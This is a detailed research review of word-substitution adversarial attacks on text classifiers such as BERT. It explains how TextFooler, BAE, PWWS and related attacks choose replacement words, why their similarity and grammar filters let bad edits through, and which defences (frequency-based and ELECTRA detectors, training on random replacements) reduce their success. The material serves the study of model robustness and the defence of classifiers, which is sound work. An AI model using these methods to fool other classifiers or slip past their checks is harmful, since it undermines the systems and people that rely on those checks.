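Chiang and Lee list the 30 nearest neighbours of several words in a headline about a private team that sets a launch date for a spaceflight. The neighbours of "team" include "squad" and "group", but also "computers", "appliance" and "chore". Those of "private" include "soldier" and "camera", and those of "sets" include "betting" and "toys". TextFooler turned the headline into "The Race is Around: Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline for Hummanitarian Spaceflight".

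Some of these edits occur because each word has only one vector for all its meanings. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's example, a method based on single words could replace "poor" with "broke" in "The restaurant service was poor". The vector list for "pie" in the broken-dish example contains "shoemaker", probably because a cobbler is both a fruit pie and a person who mends shoes.

Each form of a word also has its own vector. The neighbours of "sets" include "define", "defined", "defining" and "defines", and only the last has the right ending. Choosing replacements from a list like this can easily produce errors such as "want to knew".

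Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the neighbours are noisy and rely on a sentence-similarity filter to remove the worst ones. TextFooler changed "melrose place" to "melrose mise" without the filter and to "melrose spot" with it. The second edit is better, but it still changes a name.

New attacks still use these vectors. Liang and colleagues chose them for PivotAttack because they separate synonyms from antonyms better. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), an attack on models that process images and text together, uses them instead of a masked language model, whose suggestions depend only on context and may not match the original meaning.

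### Masked language models

BAE hides the word it wants to replace and asks BERT to fill the gap. BERT estimates

P(w | the rest of the sentence),

the probability of each word w given the words around it, and the attack takes the 50 most likely words as candidates. They usually suit the grammar, since BERT learned from a large amount of ordinary text. However, the original word plays no part in the calculation. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that if an attack hides "good" in "the food was good", BERT may suggest "bad", which fits just as well.

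A word fits its context if people could plausibly have written it there. To keep the meaning, it must also convey the same thing as the original word, and the surrounding words often don't reveal what that was. This is especially true of the words an attack ranks highest for replacement, which tend to be those the context does least to determine. A model given only the context therefore has little information about what they meant.

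BERT-Attack leaves the word it is replacing in the input when BERT generates candidates. Li and colleagues explain this with the sentence "I like the cat". If "cat" is hidden, "dog" is just as likely, but if "cat" stays in the input, BERT's suggestions should be closer to the original meaning. This also saves computing time, because BERT can produce candidates for every position at once instead of running again for each hidden word.

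BERT can suggest a word's opposite even when the original word is in its input, so for sentiment tasks Li and colleagues use a separate dictionary to remove antonyms. BERT also splits rare words into pieces, and the attack builds replacements for these words by combining suggestions for each piece. With 48 suggestions for each of three pieces, there are 110,592 combinations, which the attack ranks by how well the pieces fit together according to BERT.

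BAE's edits are usually more fluent than TextFooler's but can still change the meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan ran both attacks on the review "Our server was great and we had perfect service". TextFooler produced "Our server was tremendous and we assumed faultless services", which uses "assumed" in the wrong sense. BAE produced "Our server was decent and we had outstanding service", which reads naturally, but "decent" is much fainter praise than "great".

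*SLAM* (2026), which presents a way to watermark text from language models, includes a test that replaces words without trying to fool a classifier. One version picks random synonyms from WordNet, and the other uses BERT's top suggestion for a hidden word. A text-quality model penalised the BERT version more. The paper's explanation is that BERT tends to suggest common words that read smoothly but are vaguer than the originals, while the WordNet replacements are awkward. The BERT version also replaced more words, so the test doesn't show that its individual replacements were worse.

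### What the lists contain

Chiang and Lee measured how often these attacks replace words with real synonyms. They started with PWWS attacks on a BERT classifier for AG News. The attack succeeded on 57% of the articles, producing 4,140 edited texts with 26,600 replaced words. For each replaced word, a program guessed which WordNet meaning the original sentence used. Chiang and Lee then checked whether the new word was a synonym for that meaning, a synonym for another meaning, or another form of the same word.

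Of the replacements PWWS made, 5,398 (20.2%) were synonyms of the original word as used in the sentence, 20,055 (75.4%) were synonyms of it in some other sense, and about 3.8% were different forms of it. A second count in the paper's appendix, which adds a category for everything else, puts the first two groups at 16.2% and 73.2%.

For the other sources, they generated 30 candidates for each word that TextFooler had replaced in AG News articles. The table shows what an average list contained before any filtering.

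| Type of candidate | Counter-fitted vectors | BERT, word hidden | BERT, word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym in the right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonym in another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Another form of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Antonym | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Anything else | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

With counter-fitted vectors, this works out at one synonym in the right sense for every four or five lists of 30 words. With BERT and a hidden word, it is about one for every 12 lists. Letting BERT see the word nearly doubles the number of right-sense synonyms, as Li and colleagues would expect, but it also increases the number of antonyms by half. (Chiang and Lee say that BERT-Attack hides the word and BAE leaves it visible, but the papers that introduced the two attacks describe the opposite.)

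Chiang and Lee also classified the replacements that appeared in successful attacks on the same BERT classifier, because a long list with few good words would do no harm if the attack used only those. The PWWS figures below are from this second count.

| Type of replacement | PWWS | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym in the right sense | 16.2% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Synonym in another sense | 73.2% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
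| Another form of the same word | 3.9% | 5.0% | 7.7% |
| Antonym | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Anything else | 6.7% | 90.9% | 89.4% |

The mix of words in the TextFooler column is almost the same as in its unfiltered lists. "Anything else" made up 90.7% of an average list of vector neighbours and 90.9% of the words TextFooler used, while right-sense synonyms made up 0.7% and 0.8%. TextFooler's filters and search together therefore did almost nothing to favour real synonyms. The results were similar for three other victim models, and for TextFooler's attacks on BERT with SST-2 and IMDB, where "anything else" made up 90.1% and 88.3% of the replacements.

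Shorter lists might contain a smaller share of unrelated words. But Chiang and Lee note that shorter lists often lower the success rate, so attackers have little reason to use them.

### How far to trust these counts

The counts use WordNet to define synonyms, but WordNet leaves out many good replacements. It has no synonyms for "pie", for example, so even "tart" would count as "anything else". The share of acceptable words in TextFooler's edits is therefore probably higher than 0.8%, though the printed lists suggest that most of the remaining words are unsuitable.

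Using WordNet also favours PWWS, which takes its candidates from WordNet. Nearly all of PWWS's replacements are bound to be synonyms in some sense, so its much higher score doesn't mean that its texts read 20 times better than TextFooler's. For example, "bailiwick" counts as a synonym of "study", but it still ruins the headline.

The program that predicts each word's meaning can also pick the wrong one, in which case it counts a good synonym as bad and may count a bad one as good. Chiang and Lee mention that even a synonym in the right sense may not go with the neighbouring words, as when an attack breaks up a set phrase.

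They studied only English, and they didn't ask people to judge the words in the "anything else" group. Their figures are good evidence that these attacks seldom use dictionary synonyms in the right sense, but don't show exactly how many of the edits a reader would reject.

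## The filters for meaning and grammar, and what they let through

Most words on the candidate lists are unsuitable, so an attack relies on its filters to reject them. The usual filters catch some bad edits, but they often accept synonyms for a different sense of the original word, or suitable words in the wrong grammatical form. Stricter thresholds improve the edited texts but make attacks far less successful, partly because they also reject good edits. Language models judge meaning better than the usual filters, but they are slower and don't check grammar.

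### How each filter works

A word-similarity filter compares the vector u of the old word with the vector v of the new one, using the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The attack rejects any new word that scores below a threshold. A pair of words gets the same score in every sentence.

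A sentence-similarity filter takes context into account by comparing vectors for the original and edited texts, usually from the Universal Sentence Encoder. Many attacks give the encoder only the edited word and the seven words on either side of it, so that a single edit in a long review affects the score more.

A part-of-speech filter labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, and requires the new word to have the same label as the old one. The new word can still have the wrong form. "Know" and "knew" are both verbs, so "want to knew" passes. TextAttack's version of TextFooler also lets nouns and verbs replace each other, which would allow "is biking" to become "is motorcycle".

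A grammar filter runs a checker such as LanguageTool on both texts and rejects the edit if it adds errors.

A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how predictable the text is. For a text of n words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(w_i | the words before w_i)),

and the attack rejects edits that raise this too much. The filter can catch gibberish, but not a fluent sentence that means something else. "Terrible performance by the actor" is just as normal as "Perfect performance by the actor".

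### The thresholds of the main attacks

The table mostly follows a list by Chiang and Lee, and its similarities are cosines. A2T is a 2021 attack for producing training data, and TFAdjusted is the stricter variant of TextFooler.

| Attack | Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Grammar filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | 0.75 | None | Perplexity |
| PWWS | None | None | None |
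| TextFooler | 0.5 (0.7 in the paper) | 0.878 | Part of speech |
| BAE | None | 0.936 | Part of speech |
| BERT-Attack | None | 0.7 or lower, depending on the dataset | None |
| CLARE | None | 0.7 | None |
| A2T | 0.8 | 0.9 | Part of speech |
| TFAdjusted | 0.9 | 0.98 | Part of speech; LanguageTool |

These numbers are hard to compare across papers. Jin and colleagues give TextFooler's word threshold as 0.7, but according to a note in TextAttack's code, the released program used 0.5. Later studies also report 0.5. The lower threshold lets two word vectors be up to 60 degrees apart, instead of about 46.

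The same threshold can also appear as several different numbers. The attack of Alzantot and colleagues limits the squared distance between two word vectors to 0.5. Morris and colleagues show that for vectors of length one,

|u − v|² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v),

so this limit is a cosine of 0.75. Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack*, list it as a minimum similarity of 0.5, which would be much looser.

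TextFooler's sentence threshold appears as 0.5, 0.841 and 0.878. According to the note in TextAttack, the original program mistakenly subtracted the angle between the vectors from 1 without first dividing it by π. Its threshold of 0.5 allowed an angle of up to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. With the division, the threshold becomes 1 − 0.5/π = 0.841, and the cosine of the same angle is 0.878. BAE's threshold appears as both 0.8 and 0.936, probably for the same reason, since 1 − 0.2/π = 0.936. If so, the matching cosine would be 0.98, and BAE's filter is stricter than it looks in the table.

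### What TextFooler compares

The TextFooler paper is inconsistent about what the sentence filter compares each new text with. In the description it is the original, but in the algorithm it is the text that already contains the earlier edits. TextAttack's version also uses the already edited text, although Chiang and Lee list TextFooler as comparing with the original.

A filter that compares each new edit with the already edited text lets the meaning drift, because the two texts always differ by a single word. In one review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". If the attack made these edits from left to right, the filter would compare the text containing "motorbike" with one that already contained "baffling" and "sappy". It would never compare all three edits with the original review.

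If each edit can turn the text's vector by 0.5 radians, three edits can turn it by up to 1.5. The cosine between the final text and the original could then be as low as 0.07, even though every step passed the filter at 0.878. This worst case requires every edit to turn the vector in the same direction, which real edits rarely do.

TextAttack's version also skips the sentence filter for texts of fewer than 15 words, including some MR reviews and the five-word "Perfect performance by the actor". These texts go through only the word-similarity and part-of-speech filters, and neither checks which sense of a word the sentence uses.

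### What the filters miss

Chiang and Lee tested the filters on AG News articles that TextFooler had attacked. For each word TextFooler had replaced, they collected synonyms in the right sense and several types of bad replacement. They measured how well a word-similarity threshold could separate the right-sense synonyms from each type of bad replacement.

They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Precision is the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of right-sense synonyms that the filter accepts. A perfect filter scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

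| Type of bad replacement | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The filter detects antonyms almost perfectly, as expected with counter-fitted vectors. It rejects synonyms in the wrong sense only slightly better than chance. It does worse than chance at rejecting other forms of the same word, because a word is usually closer to its other forms, as "set" is to "sets", than to a true synonym. Raising the threshold therefore tends to remove good synonyms before it removes words with the wrong ending.

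The high scores for random words are less reassuring than they look, because random words are easier to reject than the unrelated words on TextFooler's lists, whose vectors are already fairly similar to the original word's.

#### Sentence similarity

Chiang and Lee then replaced between one and ten words per article, using one type of replacement at a time, and measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Even when the replacements were random common words, the average similarity stayed above about 0.80. TextFooler's threshold of 0.878 would reject some of these texts, but the thresholds of 0.7 or lower in BERT-Attack and CLARE would accept most of them.

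Antonyms lowered the similarity score about as much as synonyms did. Synonyms scored equally well whether they matched the right or wrong sense of the original word, and other forms of the same word scored highest. Scores within each type varied so much that no single threshold could separate good edits from bad ones. Comparing whole articles instead of 15-word windows raised all the scores.

Chiang and Lee attribute this to the encoders' training, which seldom requires them to distinguish between sentences that share nearly all their words. Two encoders trained on sentence similarity were better at separating antonyms from synonyms, but when one of them was tested on word senses, it still could not reliably tell wrong senses from right ones. A larger general-purpose encoder didn't solve the problem either.

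#### Grammar

To test LanguageTool, Chiang and Lee took 1,039 articles in which it had found no errors and put verbs in the wrong form. They changed an average of 4.37 verbs per article, but LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors per article. It reported none in an altered article that began "IBM to hires even more new workers" and went on to say that the company "plans to has" its biggest headcount since 1991.

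### Filters that make the text worse

Zhan and colleagues tested how each filter affects a whole attack by changing one filter at a time in attacks on BERT. They used AG News, MR and SST-2, and measured the edited texts with LanguageTool, perplexity and sentence similarity.

The word-similarity filter consistently increased the number of grammatical errors, which would be expected if it favours other forms of the same word. The part-of-speech filter lowered perplexity, but it also increased grammatical errors and, in most cases, slightly increased the number of changed words. When a filter rejects candidates, the attack may have to edit more words before the label changes, and each extra edit can introduce another error.

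Leaving stop words alone was more useful. It generally improved perplexity and grammar and reduced the number of edits, though fewer attacks succeeded. Sentence-similarity filters also helped on most measures, but very high thresholds on the Universal Sentence Encoder sometimes led to more grammatical errors.

For attacks that people shouldn't notice, Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend a combination without any word-similarity or part-of-speech filter. It uses up to 20 replacements per word from HowNet, requires a BERTScore of at least 0.95 and protects stop words. With TextFooler's search on MR, the combination cut the rise in perplexity from 157% to 32% and the number of added errors from 0.39 to 0.06 per text. The attack's success rate fell from 71.8% to 28.7%.

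The new source of replacements probably accounts for some of this improvement. The study also had no human readers, and LanguageTool misses many of the errors it was supposed to count.

### TFAdjusted: thresholds set by human ratings

To decide how strict the filters should be, Morris and colleagues showed pairs of words to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. The workers rated whether replacing the first word with the second would generally preserve the meaning of a sentence. Morris and colleagues used the ratings at each level of similarity to choose a word-similarity threshold of 0.90.

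They then ran the attack with sentence-similarity thresholds of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. For each threshold, ten workers rated each of 100 edited texts from 1 to 5 on how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. The researchers wanted an average rating of at least 4 ("agree") and chose 0.98. They measured similarity with a version of BERT trained to compare sentences, rather than with the Universal Sentence Encoder, so 0.98 isn't on the same scale as TextFooler's 0.878.

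TFAdjusted combines these thresholds with LanguageTool and keeps TextFooler's search. The table compares the two attacks against BERT.

| Measure | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved, TextFooler (1 to 5) | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning preserved, TFAdjusted (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Success rate, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

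The ratings rose from near "not sure" to about "agree", while the success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on each dataset. On MR, Morris and colleagues also asked people whether each text was real or altered by a computer. People answered correctly 69.2% of the time when the altered texts came from TextFooler and 58.8% when they came from TFAdjusted. Random guessing would score 50%.

On ten randomly chosen MR reviews, TextFooler succeeded nine times and TFAdjusted only once. TFAdjusted changed "some clever bits" to "some clever traits", which is a little odd but much better than TextFooler's "some clever smithereens".

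The raters often disagreed. At the chosen threshold, an average of only 5.6 of the ten raters gave the most common answer. An average rating of about 4 therefore doesn't mean that every accepted edit preserved the meaning.

#### Which filter made the difference

Morris and colleagues also removed the three filters one at a time. The table shows the attack's success rate.

| Filters | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI |
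|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| Without LanguageTool | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| Without sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% |
| Without word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% |

The word threshold stopped by far the most attacks. Without it, TFAdjusted succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, slightly more than ordinary TextFooler, even though it still used LanguageTool and the 0.98 sentence threshold. Those two filters hardly limit an attack on long reviews, so TFAdjusted depends mainly on a filter that ignores the sentence and favours other forms of the same word.

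#### What gets through

Every TFAdjusted text passed LanguageTool, so Morris and colleagues report that none contained new grammatical errors. Chiang and Lee disagree, because they found that many of the attack's edits on AG News were wrong forms of the original word. In the first successful attack in their collection, "Recall Vote" became "Recall Voted" and "world oil market" became "world oil marketed". The last successful attack had better edits, with "goods" changed to "wares" and "tax subsidies" to "taxation subsidies".

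This result occurs because the strict word threshold allows other forms of the same word, whose vectors are very similar, and LanguageTool often misses the resulting error. The human ratings might not reveal the problem either, because Morris and colleagues asked about meaning, and most readers can still tell what "world oil marketed" means.

The scores of good and bad replacements overlap, so a threshold strict enough to reject most bad ones will also reject many good ones. A low attack success rate may therefore be due to the filter rejecting good attacks rather than the victim model resisting them.

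### Language models as judges

In *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried replacing similarity scores with a language model's judgement. They counted an edited text as valid if it kept the meaning of the original. They first asked people and GPT-4 to judge texts from five attacks and recalculated the success rates using only the valid texts.

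| Attack | Success rate | Valid according to people | Valid according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 99.6% | 11.7% | 13.3% |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| A faster version of the genetic attack | 94.3% | 28.8% | 35.3% |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| A2T | 80.1% | 45.2% | 39.7% |

BAE's success rate fell by 87.9 percentage points when people removed the texts that had changed in meaning. According to the abstract, attacks can produce up to 87.9% invalid texts even with constraints such as BERTScore. But in this test, the attacks used their own filters, and the researchers measured BERTScore only afterwards. All five attacks had an average BERTScore of about 95%, so the metric barely reflected the large differences that people saw.

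#### Training the judge

GPT-4 would be slow and expensive to run at every step of an attack, so Zhou and colleagues used it to train a smaller judge. They collected about 13,700 edited texts from TextFooler, BERT-Attack and PWWS. GPT-4 scored each text from 1 to 5 on how well it preserved the original meaning and explained the score. They then trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, to produce similar explanations and scores.

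The small judge gave exactly the same score as people 86% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-4. Both were within one point 99% of the time. The small judge's closer match is surprising because GPT-4 supplied its training data. The two models gave exactly the same score only 66% of the time.

The 99% figure is also weak evidence of the judge's accuracy. In the researchers' larger benchmark, every attack had an average score below 3, so most texts probably scored between 1 and 3. A judge that gave every text a 2 would be within one point on all of these. A one-point error matters because raising the acceptance threshold from 3 to 4 can cut the success rate by more than half.

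#### The judge as a filter

Zhou and colleagues then put the judge inside four attacks (A2T, BAE, PWWS and TextFooler) and compared it with stricter versions of the usual filters. The table gives averages for MR. They used GPT-4 to classify which of the successful texts were valid.

| Filter | Success rate | Success with a valid text | Seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attack's own filters | 86.2% | 25.6% | 2.9 |
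| Universal Sentence Encoder, at least 0.90 | 25.6% | 12.9% | 3.4 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder, at least 0.95 | 4.7% | 3.5% | 7.3 |
| BERTScore, at least 0.90 | 42.4% | 14.7% | 6.9 |
| BERTScore, at least 0.95 | 22.9% | 9.1% | 8.1 |
| Trained judge, at least 3 | 52.3% | 37.8% | 34.1 |
| Trained judge, at least 4 | 24.5% | 19.8% | 64.9 |

Even with a BERTScore of at least 0.95, about 60% of the successful texts were invalid. With the stricter encoder threshold, only about a quarter were invalid, but almost no attacks succeeded.

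With the judge at a threshold of 3, a similar share of texts were invalid, but the search found valid attacks on 37.8% of the reviews, more than ten times as many as with the strict encoder. This is good evidence that strict similarity thresholds reject many acceptable edits. TFAdjusted's success rate of 10.6% on MR may therefore understate how often a valid attack exists, though the two studies tested meaning differently.

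The judge helps more during an attack than afterwards. When Zhou and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on MR and then removed every text that scored below 3, the success rate was 16.0%. The rate was 58.0% when the judge rejected such texts during the search. TextFooler normally stops at its first success, so a check at the end can only discard the text, while a check during the search lets the attack try another word.

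The judge has an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on GPT-4's scores, and GPT-4 was also used to decide which texts were valid. The judge may therefore have learned GPT-4's mistakes. Human ratings of the texts in the table would be a fairer test.

The judge also measures only meaning, and some of the edits it accepted are still bad English. In a film review containing the phrase "the greatest movie ever", TextFooler replaced "greatest" with "worst" before the judge was added and with "noblest", which is still praise, afterward. In a Yelp review, BAE changed "it really wasn't worth seeing" to "it almost wasn't needed seeing". An attack with this judge would still need a better grammar filter than LanguageTool.

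## Why the search favours odd words, and how edits add up

The filters leave a shortlist of replacements for each word, and the search usually picks the one that lowers the correct label's probability most. That score doesn't measure whether the result is good English, so the search can choose an odd word over several good synonyms. Most attacks also make several edits per text, and a single bad edit can spoil the whole text.

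### One odd word among five

For example, a film review begins "A touching story about two brothers", and a classifier gives it a 97% probability of being positive. Five replacements for "touching" have passed the filters. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Replacement | Probability of "positive" | How it reads |
|---|---|---|
| moving | 0.96 | Well |
| poignant | 0.95 | Well |
| stirring | 0.93 | Well |
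| affecting | 0.90 | Well, if a little formal |
| tactile | 0.71 | Wrong sense of "touching" |

The search picks "tactile" over the four good words. An attacker who chose at random would get a good word four times out of five.

The search probably passes over good synonyms because the classifier has learned that "moving" and "poignant" appear in praise, just as "touching" does, so swapping one for another hardly changes the score. The words that do change it tend to be ones the classifier has rarely seen or ones with a different meaning. A longer candidate list makes this worse, since each extra candidate gives an odd word another chance to get the lowest score.

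TextFooler's preference for similar texts on its last edit doesn't help if the only candidate that changes the label is a bad one.

### Testing the explanation

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, used counter-fitted vectors to measure how similar the replacements were to the original words. TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE all tended to choose words with low similarity. This is consistent with the search favouring odd words, but it doesn't show that the search is responsible, because most candidate words are distant from the original anyway.

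The fixed rules that Berger and colleagues tested are better evidence because they all draw on the same lists. Without filters, choosing the nearest neighbour fooled BERT on 55.5% of MR reviews, a random neighbour on 68.3%, and the farthest on 78.3%. On SNLI, the rates were 58.0%, 70.0% and 81.0%, respectively. More distant words are more likely to change the label, so a search for label changes will tend to find distant words.

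Strict filters left most words without any replacement, and the three rules then gave almost the same results on MR (11.1%, 11.5% and 12.3%). The search can only favour odd words if it has enough words to choose from.

The effect doesn't show up in every measure. Chiang and Lee found that synonyms in the right sense made up the same tiny share of TextFooler's final choices as of its candidate lists. The lists contained so few of these synonyms that the search could hardly have lowered their share.

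### Rare words

In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) looked at how often the original words and their replacements appear in the victim's training data. They ran PWWS, the genetic attack and two simple attacks against RoBERTa. Both simple attacks replace randomly chosen words with WordNet synonyms. One picks a synonym at random, and the other picks the synonym that changes the score most.

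The table gives typical word counts in the IMDB training reviews, converted from the average logarithms that Mozes and colleagues report.

| Attack | Original word | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Random synonym | 2,000 | 30 |
| Synonym chosen by score | 2,000 | 37 |
| Genetic | 670 | 40 |
| PWWS | 990 | 81 |

The replacements are 12 to 67 times rarer than the original words. Synonyms picked at random are just as rare as those chosen by score, so most of the rarity comes from the synonym lists, since a common word's synonyms are mostly less common than the word itself. The search did add to the rarity when attacking an LSTM, an older type of network, where the synonyms chosen by score were about half as common as the random ones.

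Rarity alone also isn't enough to fool the model. Random synonyms lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB from 93.4% to 87.3%, while synonyms chosen by score lowered it to 41.5%. Both sets of replacements were about equally rare, so the larger drop came from choosing the particular words that mislead this model.

Hauser and colleagues found the same pattern for TextFooler. On AG News, the median original word appeared 736 times in the training data and the median replacement 18 times. BERT-Attack was an exception, with medians of 585 and 344. Hauser and colleagues suggest that its loose filters let it find more effective common words, while the other attacks have to rely on words unfamiliar to the model.

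#### Detecting attacks by word frequency

Mozes and colleagues turned this pattern into a detector. It replaces each rare word in a text with a more common word of similar meaning, which gives a second text x*. It then flags the original text x if

F_c(x) − F_c(x*) > γ,

where c is the label that the victim gave x, F_c is the probability of that label and γ is a threshold.

In one example, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and RoBERTa classified the edited text as negative with a probability of 56.3%. When the detector changed "impertinent" back to "smart" and "odoriferous" back to "sweet", the probability of "positive" returned to 99.9%.

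On IMDB, the detector caught 76.4% of the successful PWWS texts and 81.5% of those from the genetic attack, while wrongly flagging 9.3% of normal reviews. On the short texts of SST-2, it caught 65.6% and 57.0% respectively, and wrongly flagged 11.4% of normal texts. An attacker could try to avoid detection by using only replacements as common as the original words. In preliminary tests, this restriction made the attacks much weaker because it left fewer candidates.

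Word frequency is a poor way to detect some attacks. *RTD-Guard* compares detectors by the chance that they rate an attacked text as more suspicious than a normal one, where guessing would score 50%. On AG News, the frequency method scored 91.0% on PWWS and 84.2% on TextFooler, but only 71.6% on BAE and 72.9% on TFAdjusted.

The result for BAE is surprising because Hauser and colleagues found that its replacements on AG News were even rarer than TextFooler's, with a median of four appearances. One possible reason is that BAE's replacements are often unrelated to the original word, so swapping one for a common synonym wouldn't restore the original meaning.

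*RTD-Guard* proposes a detector that instead looks for words that don't fit their context. The detector uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to tell which words in a text another model had replaced. It masks the five most suspicious words and checks how far the victim model's confidence shifts. The detector scored between 97.5% and 98.4% on the same four attacks. Even TFAdjusted's texts, which had passed the strictest filters, contained words that ELECTRA could recognise as replacements.

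#### Rare words and larger models

Recent large language models may handle rare words better. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tested ten of them, including versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 4. Each test item was a pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model passed if it gave the grammatical one a higher probability. In the seven models without extra training to follow instructions, making the nouns, verbs and adjectives about 160 times rarer greatly lowered the sentences' probability but reduced accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points.

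Most of the losses came from items that depend on knowing a particular word, such as whether a verb can take an object. The study covers grammar rather than classification, so rare words might still fool these models. But it is a reason not to assume that an explanation based on BERT and RoBERTa applies to much larger models.

### Edits fall on the words that matter most

Importance ranking is a second cause of bad edits. It directs the attack to the words that most affect the label, which in a film review are mostly words of praise or criticism. Replacing "great" with "decent" changes the opinion the review expresses, whereas replacing "film" with a loose synonym would do little harm.

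For each word, Hauser and colleagues checked which label's training texts used it most, relative to the length of those texts. For TextFooler on AG News, that label was the correct topic for 67% of the original words but only 25% of the replacements, about what one would expect from words unrelated to the topic.

Yelp has only two labels, so such words would match the correct one about half the time. On Yelp, the share fell from 73% to 45% for TextFooler and from 75% to 34% for PWWS. The attacks therefore tended to add words more typical of the wrong label as well as remove evidence for the correct one. Any model that is sensitive to individual words would shift toward the wrong label.

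Even so, these shifts don't usually reverse the meaning of a long review. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate the sentiment of attacked IMDB reviews. The ratings matched the original label for 93% of the reviews with which TextFooler fooled RoBERTa, and for 82% to 86% with three other attacks.

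A 200-word review has plenty of other sentences that express the same opinion, while a one-sentence review may have only one adjective that shows it. This would explain why the volunteers in the LBA experiments agreed with the original label much less often on MR than on IMDB. The second cause is therefore mainly a problem for short texts, at least as measured by whether readers still give the same label.

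### How edits add up

Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every one of its edits preserves the meaning. They estimate the share of successful attacks that are valid as

P(valid) ≈ Σ_i p(i) × q^i,

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks with i edits and q is the chance that one edit is acceptable. For TextFooler, q is 0.24, because that was the share of its edits that people in their survey at least somewhat agreed preserved the meaning.

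A text with one edit is then valid 24% of the time, one with two edits 5.8% of the time, and one with three 1.4%. According to Chiang and Lee, TextFooler changes about nine words in an average AG News article. At that rate, fewer than one text in 300,000 would be valid.

Nearly all the valid attacks must therefore come from texts with one or two edits. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on the training data, these texts made up 11% of its successes on AG News and 26% on Yelp. Even if they all had only one edit, they would contribute valid attacks equal to at most 0.11 × 0.24 = 2.6% of all successes on AG News and 6.2% on Yelp.

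Hauser and colleagues estimate that, across both datasets, about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks are valid, as are slightly fewer of PWWS's, under 2% of BERT-Attack's and about 1% of BAE's.

By the same formula, each edit would need an 84% chance of being acceptable for half of all four-edit texts to be valid. For nine-edit texts, each edit would need a 93% chance.

#### Is the estimate too generous?

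The formula assumes that the edits in a text are independent, which Hauser and colleagues acknowledge is false. They argue that the true share of valid attacks is probably even lower, for two reasons. All the attacks except PWWS favour similarity to the original text when choosing the last edit, so that edit tends to be milder than the others. And people are probably less willing to say that a text keeps its meaning when it contains several changes, even if each change would be acceptable alone.

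The first reason is weaker than it looks. If last edits are milder, the earlier ones must be worse than average, which lowers the figure for texts with many edits. But in a text with a single edit, that edit is also the last one, so its chance of being acceptable should be higher than 24%. Single-edit texts contribute most to the estimate.

Some texts may also be easier to edit well than others, which would raise the true share. Suppose q is 0.48 for half the texts and zero for the rest. The average is still 0.24, but two edits survive in 0.5 × 0.48² = 11.5% of texts, twice the share the formula gives.

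A direct count by Zhou and colleagues also gave higher figures. People judged whole texts, and 17.8% of TextFooler's and 11.7% of BAE's kept their meaning. The two studies used different questions and data, so the formula may not explain the gap. In both, most successful attacks changed the meaning, but the range of 1% to 4% may well be too low.

#### Small changes that the filter misses

TextFooler's sentence filter has a related problem. It compares each new text with the previous version, so small changes can pile up. When Hauser and colleagues made it compare every text with the original, using the same threshold, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Many of its successes had therefore drifted further from the original than the threshold seems to allow.

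### Training on random replacements

If attacks work mainly by giving the model unfamiliar text, then making such text familiar should stop many of them. Hauser and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning BERT on extra copies of its training texts, in which they had replaced up to 40% of the words. They chose the most important words, and took the replacements at random from those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. A candidate v for the word w had the probability

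P(v) = (1 − cos(w, v)) / Σ_u (1 − cos(w, u)),

where u runs over all the candidates. This favours distant words, as the attacks do.

Training on random words of the same kind as TextFooler's carefully chosen ones cut the attack's success rate from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp. BERT's accuracy on normal texts hardly changed. On AG News, this worked slightly better than adding about 103,000 texts that TextFooler itself had produced, which left a success rate of 56.2%.

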